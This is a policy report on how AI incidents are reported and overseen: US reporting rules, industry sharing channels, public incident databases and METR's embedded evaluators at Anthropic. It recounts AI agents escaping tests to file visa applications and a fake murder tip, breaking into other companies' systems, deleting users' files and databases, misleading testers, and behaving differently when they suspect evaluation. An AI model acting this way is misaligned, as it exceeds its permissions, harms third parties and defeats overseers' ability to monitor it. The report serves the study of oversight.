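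They still leave companies much discretion. The visa applications fit the definition fairly well if they count as significant, since the model left its practice environment. The homicide tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had prohibited actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Submitting an invented murder tip surely breaks an implicit limit, yet a company could argue that a message in a spam folder was not significant. The three agencies left a severity scoring system for future work.

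The NSA's announcement makes the scope less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that is not in the joint definition. A company that relied on the announcement might not report an agent that took over an internal system but had no effect outside the company. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices but do not require them to (NSA, 2026).

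The table compares these requests with federal and state rules that apply to companies in general and with two measures not yet in force.

| Measure | Who reports | To whom, and how soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies | The government, affected parties and the public, immediately | Presented as compulsory, with no stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Companies training or testing AI agents | The same three audiences | Voluntary |
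| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Companies listed on a stock exchange | Investors, within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Binding |
| State laws on data breaches | Companies that expose certain personal data | The people affected and sometimes regulators, at a speed that varies by state | Binding |
| Critical infrastructure rules under a 2022 law | Operators of services such as power and water | CISA, within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
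| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | The Commerce Department, within seven days | A bill |

The two binding rules probably did not apply to the visa applications. Anthropic was not a listed company at the time, and there is no indication that the model exposed anyone's personal data. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) concludes that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the company then misled customers about safety, but the company could more easily avoid misleading them by saying nothing.

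The critical infrastructure rules might help organisations warn others when an AI agent attacks them. However, *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September that key details were still uncertain.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. It would require reports on safety incidents, dangerous capabilities and security breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would set the thresholds after consulting developers, and would have to pass the most serious reports to leaders in Congress within 48 hours. If the bill had been law and had covered the visa applications, and if Anthropic found them on 28 September, the company's report would have been due by 5 October, three days before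 it contacted the State Department.

### How companies warn one another

The main private channel for warnings between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as a new way to make it answer dangerous requests;
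- attempts by outsiders to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
- abilities that could threaten public safety or national security.

The information goes to the other members. Companies outside the Forum, including xAI and Mistral, have no right to see it, and neither do regulators or the organisations that a member's agents might attack.

The best-known use of this channel serves commercial interests as much as safety. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to share signs of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Much less public evidence exists about how members use it for incidents. The agreement's three categories fit misuse by outsiders better than an agent escaping a test on its own, although such an escape could count as a dangerous ability. Anthropic's search in July followed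 a public announcement, which people outside the Forum could also see. In the following months, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had also escaped from tests.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a broader scheme called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. The scheme is part of a project with more than 15 organisations, including CrowdStrike, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Verizon Business. Most of them use or defend AI systems and do not build frontier models. Anyone can submit an incident, and contributors receive anonymised data about other people's incidents. MITRE also keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. The sharing scheme helps a bank learn how criminals have fooled another bank's AI. It is less suited to telling developers how their own agents misbehave, and there is little public evidence that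 it has changed what frontier developers do.

A third channel may follow the model of information sharing and analysis centres, which the banking, electricity and other industries have used for years to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up such a centre for AI. It would share warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, reaching many likely victims that the Forum leaves out. But the plan did not specify who could join, or whether a developer would have to report its own agents. In November 2026 NIST still listed sharing incident information as future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities.

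### How aviation does it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after misunderstanding the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

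1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. At least two experts read it, and they may call the reporter for details.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the people who can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport.
4. NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back to that person as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details from the report.
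5. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter passes on lessons from them.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had not found that person in violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all.

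Like NASA, the Forum and MITRE cannot punish anyone, but the Forum is less independent because the companies that send it reports also fund it. In the federal government, NIST looks like the natural equivalent of NASA because it sets standards and does not regulate, although officials at its centre responsible for AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The task force is even further from the aviation model. One of its co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, so a company that reports an incident to the task force is telling an official whose agency can take it to court.

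MITRE also removes names, and California will do so in its yearly reports. Removing names protects pilots well because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it protects frontier developers much less because there are only a handful. Individual engineers would be harder to identify than companies, so a scheme that took reports directly from them might come closer to the protection the aviation system provides.

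None of the AI channels offers an equivalent of the FAA's immunity. The task force acknowledged Anthropic's report but warned in the same statement that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Under the FAA's rule, Anthropic might have avoided a penalty for the visa applications, which were unintentional and harmed nobody, but probably not for the Mythos 5 break-in, because the rule excludes accidents and the break-in harmed other companies.

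There are probably many incidents to report. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. But even 100,000 reports would not show how often escapes happen, just as the aviation figures do not show how often flying errors happen, because people choose what to report. Such reports are most useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for.

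### Why companies hold back

Liability is the most serious obstacle to sharing incidents. A useful report explains which safeguard failed, when staff found out and what they already knew. Hoefer points out that these facts are also valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Staying silent is less risky when the victim is unlikely to notice the incident. The Philadelphia police, for example, were unlikely to notice a message in their spam folder.

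The usual approach is to protect the report but still allow punishment for the conduct it describes, which is roughly what the FAA does and what GovAI proposes to test for AI. Officials seem more willing to offer this protection to victims than to developers. On 12 November the task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators describe attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Extending the protection to developers would be harder to defend politically, because their own models cause the harm. It would also need limits, since a regulator's promise of leniency cannot stop an injured person from suing.

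**Trade secrets** are a weaker excuse for not sharing incidents. A full transcript may reveal how a company trains its models, but another developer rarely needs one. After Anthropic's break-ins, the most useful warning would have been a single sentence telling developers to check whether exercises from outside partners were really disconnected from the internet. That would reveal nothing about how Claude works, and it would be especially useful to any competitor with the same partner.

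Security justifies some delay in publishing incidents. If a company describes an open flaw in a government website, attackers may exploit it before it is fixed. A scheme can first warn the people who can fix the flaw, then publish the lesson. Restricting the warning to a few trusted companies is safer still, but it leaves out potential victims. Hugging Face, for example, was not a member of the Forum when OpenAI's agents broke in.

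**Antitrust law** in the United States can prohibit competitors from exchanging sensitive information, such as prices, costs and product plans, or from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was limiting how much the Forum's members shared about distillation.

The antitrust risk of sharing ordinary security warnings is low. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit antitrust exemption and protection from some lawsuits. But the act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for only months at a time. The act is also about threats to computer systems, so it would probably cover a warning that an agent can break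 into other companies' networks, but not a warning that a model has become good at designing pathogens.

The legal risk grows when companies move from sharing facts to agreeing on a response. Suppose three developers learn that AI agents can escape through a testing tool they all use. They can tell one another about the fault, and each can decide on its own to delay its next model until it has fixed the fault. But if they agree that none of them will release a model before March, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply, even if safety was their only motive. A government order to wait would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

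## Public incident databases: what press reports can show

Reports to a state office or an industry group are mostly confidential, so researchers and journalists studying AI incidents rely on public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. All three depend mainly on news reports but have different rules about what to include.

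### How each database finds incidents

Members of the public and experts submit news stories and other documents to AIID, and editors decide whether these describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. To judge whether the system's part was important, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

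The editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, so many of their incident titles contain the word "reportedly". They attach every report about the same event to one numbered record, so a later lawsuit adds a document to that record instead of creating a new incident.

AIAAIC has a wider scope, covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), AIAAIC looks for cases in which such systems cause harm or people misuse them, with particular attention to transparency and accountability. Its entries list the developer, the deployer (the organisation using the system), the system's purpose, what prompted the news coverage, the ethical issues, the harms and the responses, along with a summary and links.

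AIM is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that began in November 2024:

1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event, and AIM retrieves the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
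3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the label that most of them received.
4. Another model reads three of the articles and writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The system finds the ten most similar events already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a trial held a year after an accident may produce a second record.

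By late November 2026, AIID's numbering of its records had reached at least 1,836. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards at the start of that month. AIAAIC's total is less certain. Popchanovska and colleagues imported 1,478 entries from it, but they write that its system for classifying harms drew on more than 2,000 incidents.

AIM is ten times the size of AIID partly because it includes hazards, which have a low threshold for inclusion. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, OECD's system recorded this as two separate hazards. AIM's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 at OECD's next available count, which included entries up to 16 September. Merging duplicates could explain the drop.

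### One chatbot, three records

In November 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada did not give him a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

The *Air Canada* page in the AI Incident Database (AIID) dates the incident to 11 November 2022 and attaches six reports. The OECD's AIM record, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), uses the date of the news coverage, 15 February 2024. A chart of incidents by year would therefore show the case in 2022 or 2024, depending on the database. AIID's editors also mention that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.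 AIM's automated summary omits both points and describes a "direct link" between the system's malfunction and the passenger's loss.

Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article from each database's entry on the case, and the three articles give different impressions of how Air Canada responded. In AIID's article, the airline said it would comply with the ruling. In AIAAIC's, a representative admitted that the chatbot had been misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. In AIM's, the airline said it would update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. The statements are compatible, but a researcher who read only one could conclude that Air Canada had accepted responsibility or that it had refused to.

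### What standard fields make possible

The OECD has developed a common reporting framework, a standard set of questions about each incident. They cover the harm and who suffered it, the industry, the data and the model, the system's task and output, and any action taken in response. The OECD argues that the world needs a shared method and a central repository because reporting is compulsory in some countries and voluntary in others. It has also been working on a way for people to submit incidents directly in this format, which would make AIM less dependent on the press.

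Suppose a hospital in Canada and another in France each find that a program for sorting emergency patients misses strokes. If one reports a problem with "an algorithm" and the other, in French, with "un logiciel", nobody may connect the two reports. If both fill in the product's name, version and task, and the type of harm, a simple search will find both reports, and the manufacturer can look for a shared cause. Separate fields for the date of the harm and the date of the report would also have prevented the disagreement about Air Canada.

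Standard fields are useful only to the extent that they are filled in accurately. In AIM's record of pupils who cheated in exams with AI-equipped smart glasses, its model assigned the glasses the highest level of autonomy, "human-out-of-the-loop", even though a pupil has to wear them and write down the answers. Another record describes an AI agent that chose a gene therapy and guided an injection into a mouse's brain. The model classified this event as an incident rather than a hazard, although, according to the summary, nobody reported any harm.

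AIM also has two records from 30 October about the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In one, the hackers used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, while in the other, human hackers carried out the theft without AI. The models summarise the articles they receive, and nobody checks which version is correct.

### How organisations respond

Popchanovska and colleagues used the three databases to study what happens after an incident. They collected 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from AIM, and kept one news article for each. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list every action that each article reported as a response, excluding preventive measures from before the incident.

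The model found no such action in 2,803 articles, which left 6,902. The researchers lost nine more because the model's output was in the wrong format. The model assigned each of the remaining 6,893 articles up to five labels from an expanded version of the MIT taxonomy of risk mitigations.

The commonest response was an investigation of the incident, which appeared in about a third of the entries. Incident reporting was almost as common, and about a quarter of the entries involved courts or the police. The researchers added four categories to the taxonomy:

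- **Corrective and restrictive actions**, such as switching off a feature. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority.
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions**, such as the Italian order itself, a lawsuit or a fine.
- **Financial, economic and market controls**, such as compensation, or removing a product from sale.
- **Avoidance and denial**, when the responsible company rejects blame, says there was no harm or refuses to act.

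Between 53% and 62% of the classified entries, depending on the database, had at least one label from these categories. The original taxonomy was based on guidance for organisations, so it covered little of the action that courts and regulators take against them. In practice, outside pressure is a large part of the response, or at least of the response that journalists see.

Lawsuits and fines are public, but a company may retrain a model or rewrite an internal policy without telling anyone. Denial appeared in only about 4% of entries, probably an undercount, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. The same incident can also have several entries, one from each database, as Air Canada's did. And an entry shows only that an article mentioned a response, not that the company kept its promise or that the response worked.

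Using a language model adds further errors. To test the first step, the researchers used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare 375 extracted actions with the original articles. It rated 87% of them faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification such as "allegedly", and errors were most common in non-English articles.

For the second step, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices. Agreement between two sets of labels was the number they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. If one person chose "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chose "investigation" and "fine", they shared one label out of three, so their agreement was 33%. Across the entries, the two people had 66% agreement with each other, while the model had 76% agreement with one and 81% with the other.

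The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but its labels could still be wrong. Both it and the human annotators had only the names of the labels, not their definitions, so a company that merely answered a journalist's question might have received the label "incident reporting". One of the plainer mistakes involved an article about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer. The article received a label for restricting a system, but the restriction it mentioned was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news tool.

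### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

News reports often cite counts from these databases as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful. Booth (2026), in TIME, cited AIID figures showing that reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and had passed the 2024 total by October 2025. The invented figures below show how a count can rise even as a product becomes safer for each user.

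| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful events per million users | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that the press reports | 5% | 8% |
| Events in the press | 50 | 120 |
| Database records per event in the press | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Database records | 55 | 150 |

The number of records almost triples, from 55 to 150, even though the risk to each user halves. Total harm still grows by half because there are three times as many users, and a regulator may reasonably care more about that figure. Someone who sees only the record counts cannot calculate either the risk per user or the total harm. The count may also fall as a problem gets worse, for example if fake citations in court filings become so common that newspapers stop reporting them.

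Aviation avoids this difficulty by measuring deaths against distance travelled. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI, the equivalent of distance might be the number of conversations or the hours that agents work. Developers have these figures for their own services, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that they publish little about how people use their models.

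The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of AI news is a poor substitute for a measure of AI use. A month of heavy reporting on AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses similar shares to follow 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that coverage of some is growing, while coverage of others is declining or comes and goes. These shares are useful for studying what the press pays attention to.

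Editors' choices also affect the count. AIID added 109 records between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that these came from a deliberate search of Kosovo's local media, and warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The 148 records also include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

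The databases still have some value. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and helping insurers estimate risk. Press reports are of little help to insurers, though, because insurers need to know how often incidents happen.

### What does not reach the press

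The search in Kosovo shows that the databases can miss many incidents that only local media report. Other incidents do not appear in any newspaper because the victims never find out about them. For example, job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool usually learn only that they were rejected.

The largest gap in coverage is incidents inside AI companies, which editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can add only after somebody discloses them. AIID's *Large language model developers* page lists incidents from company tests, including the breach of Hugging Face and a break-in by Claude Opus 4.7. The record of the break-in is dated 30 July 2026, when Anthropic announced it. AIID's rule on near harm also excludes cases in which a system's own safeguards worked, although such cases can show which dangerous actions models attempt.

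Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, suggests two remedies. A mandatory repository under federal oversight would collect first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel would let engineers describe failures without fear of reprisal. The anonymous channel is probably easier to set up, but it would not reveal failures that engineers had missed.

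### Reporting beyond frontier models

Even complete reports from frontier developers would leave out a growing share of AI use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act, with its threshold for computing power, does not equip the state to monitor open models and AI agents. People can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Agents are also becoming everyday products. Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its release in September.

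Matias and Zhang propose several changes:

- **Different criteria for risk.** The rules would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.
- **Reports from the whole supply chain.** These would come from everyone involved in putting a model to use as well as from its developer.
- **Shared standards** for reporting incidents and for analysing them afterwards.
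- **Cheaper reporting and rules on conflicts of interest**, because they believe the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator should therefore trust logs of what an agent did more than the agent's explanation.

The Toronto worm was a demonstration, but AIID contains real examples of the same reporting gap. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory, and the same model reportedly deleted a software engineer's live database. Both events fall far below the level of harm at which the state laws on frontier AI require a developer to report. In another case, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted website exploits and impersonated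 staff at the research organisation Epoch AI. The state laws do not require reports from a firm that only runs other companies' models.

The strongest objection is practical. "Autonomy" is a matter of judgement, and companies would have a reason to understate it, just as New York City employers have a reason to understate the role of their hiring tools. Millions of users could also send more reports of deleted files than the state's new AI office could read. A narrower duty might avoid most of these problems, such as one covering only businesses whose agents can move money, control equipment or change other people's data. It would still miss someone who runs an open model at home, so the first useful report in that case would probably have to come from the victim.

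## Outside evaluators inside a company: METR at Anthropic

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, have been able to look for internal failures at Anthropic, with much the same access to its systems and staff as Anthropic's own employees. METR can publish what they find. Journalists can report on an AI company's internal failures only after somebody discloses them.

The idea comes from a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei promised that Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. The company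 announced the METR team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### What the team can see and publish

METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on laptops the company supplies. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

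This kind of access is most useful for finding problems that the company has overlooked. Someone who reviews a finished risk report can test its argument, but won't see problems its writers didn't know about. For example, Anthropic failed for about eleven months to notice a gap in its filters for blocking help with biological weapons. An evaluator who could inspect the filters and ask engineers about exceptions might have found the gap sooner, though Anthropic's own staff had the same opportunity and missed it.

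METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. Сизов's examples are customers' data, confidential communications with lawyers, and details of how the company's models are built. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it considers them justified, provided it does not reveal what it removed.

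Suppose METR finds that Anthropic left a safeguard off for a week while testing a new model design. Anthropic could make METR remove the description of the design, but not the fact that the safeguard was off. METR could then tell readers that some technical details were missing and whether it agreed with removing them.

The category for legal communications may be wider than it sounds. Companies often involve lawyers when they investigate a serious failure, as OpenAI did after its agents breached Hugging Face, and may then claim that the results are confidential. METR could publicly object to such a claim but would still have to leave the results out.

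Under the general approach to redactions that METR described in a post of 14 October, it may disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The second disclosure is more useful, because a reader who learns only that a company cut ten passages cannot tell whether it removed trivial details or the main evidence.

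### The other evaluators, and who pays

Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include expertise and independence. An evaluator must know how to assess the most capable models and understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The evaluator should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

Anthropic is working with two other evaluators. SecureBio is a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, on which METR does little work. Accenture is a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will lead its work for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they follow their developer's intentions, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of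 work over five years.

METR does not accept cash from AI companies and relies on donors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic says that money from a common pool or from governments would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may meet the criterion of financial independence in a narrow sense. But the two companies have had a partnership since December 2025 to help businesses use Claude, so a harsh public report by Accenture could hurt sales of a product it profits from.

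Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face may have an interest in the subject, but her point about repeatable tests is sound, because readers depend less on one team's judgement if a second team can run the same test.

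### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's most detailed study of Anthropic so far appeared on 5 November. It examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Brinsa, so it began well before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still received more than it had expected. METR did not ask for direct access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer it.

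The dates when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees were among the most useful information. Suppose the company gives its staff a much stronger model in April but never sells it. An outsider who follows only public releases would conclude that progress had stopped that spring, even though the new model was already helping to build the next one. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

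Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and the evidence varied in quality:

- **Benchmarks.** Anthropic has its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.
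- **Interviews.** One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.
- **Staff polls.** In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight.

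The difference between 12 and two is plausible, because people who write code much faster still have to wait for training runs, and many of the extra experiments will fail. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the increase. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI.

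Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

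Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them for that reason. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

The argument has some force, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would spread the risk that METR was studying. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a given cut served. One remedy would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could report whether it agreed with METR. The public still could not check the evidence directly, but it would no longer have to rely on one team.

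For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier for the team in its offices, perhaps because the study had already begun by then. Future reports will show how much difference the new terms make. The "narrow" categories will not be narrow in practice if Anthropic can use them to remove the same kind of evidence because it concerns the design or training of its models.

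METR is separately investigating Anthropic's own incidents. In August, Anthropic was collecting material for METR when it found the fourth break-in by one of its models. In late November, METR's home page featured its investigation of OpenAI's agents and its study of Anthropic's research, but no findings about Anthropic's incidents. Those findings will be a harder test of the arrangement than the research study, because they could show what the company's staff knew and how they responded.

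### Other terms of access

The arrangement seems generous compared with METR's previous ones. For the report METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. METR's *Progress Report* adds that the companies provided non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

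Two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test new models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. That November, the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

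| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see or use | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | The best internal models, their written reasoning and some internal information | Its conclusions, with non-public evidence that the companies approved |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact. It removed nothing |
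| METR's study of research speed, November 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training data on their progress, and staff, but not the unreleased models | Its broad conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, offices and staff, much as an employee would | Its own reports. Anthropic can redact only agreed categories and has no veto |
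| British and American government institutes | New models, including some before release | Some test results, under agreements with the developers |

The rows cannot simply be ranked by level of access. METR could run the four companies' best models in the spring but saw much less of their records, while in the autumn it studied Anthropic's unreleased models only through documents and interviews. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment claims came out five days after the October announcement but was done under older, weaker terms.

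Government institutes have some advantages over METR. They have public funding, and their staff can work with secret information about weapons that a non-profit may not see. But institutes that are independent of companies can still depend on politicians, as the request that the American centre give informal reports to a White House office suggests.

Tests before release are also less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would otherwise. Better access to the model alone will not fix this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Records of what models do during ordinary work are therefore especially valuable, and an evaluator inside the company is much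 better placed to see them.

### What may staff tell an evaluator? The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who relies on interviews needs employees who feel free to answer. On 9 October, six days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

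According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

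Both accounts could be partly true. A company can approve of contact with an evaluator and still forbid an employee to send it certain files, and the employee can reasonably think that the evaluator's question covers those files. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. How much METR was involved in the other two cases is also unclear, since the reported remark about it concerns Korbak.

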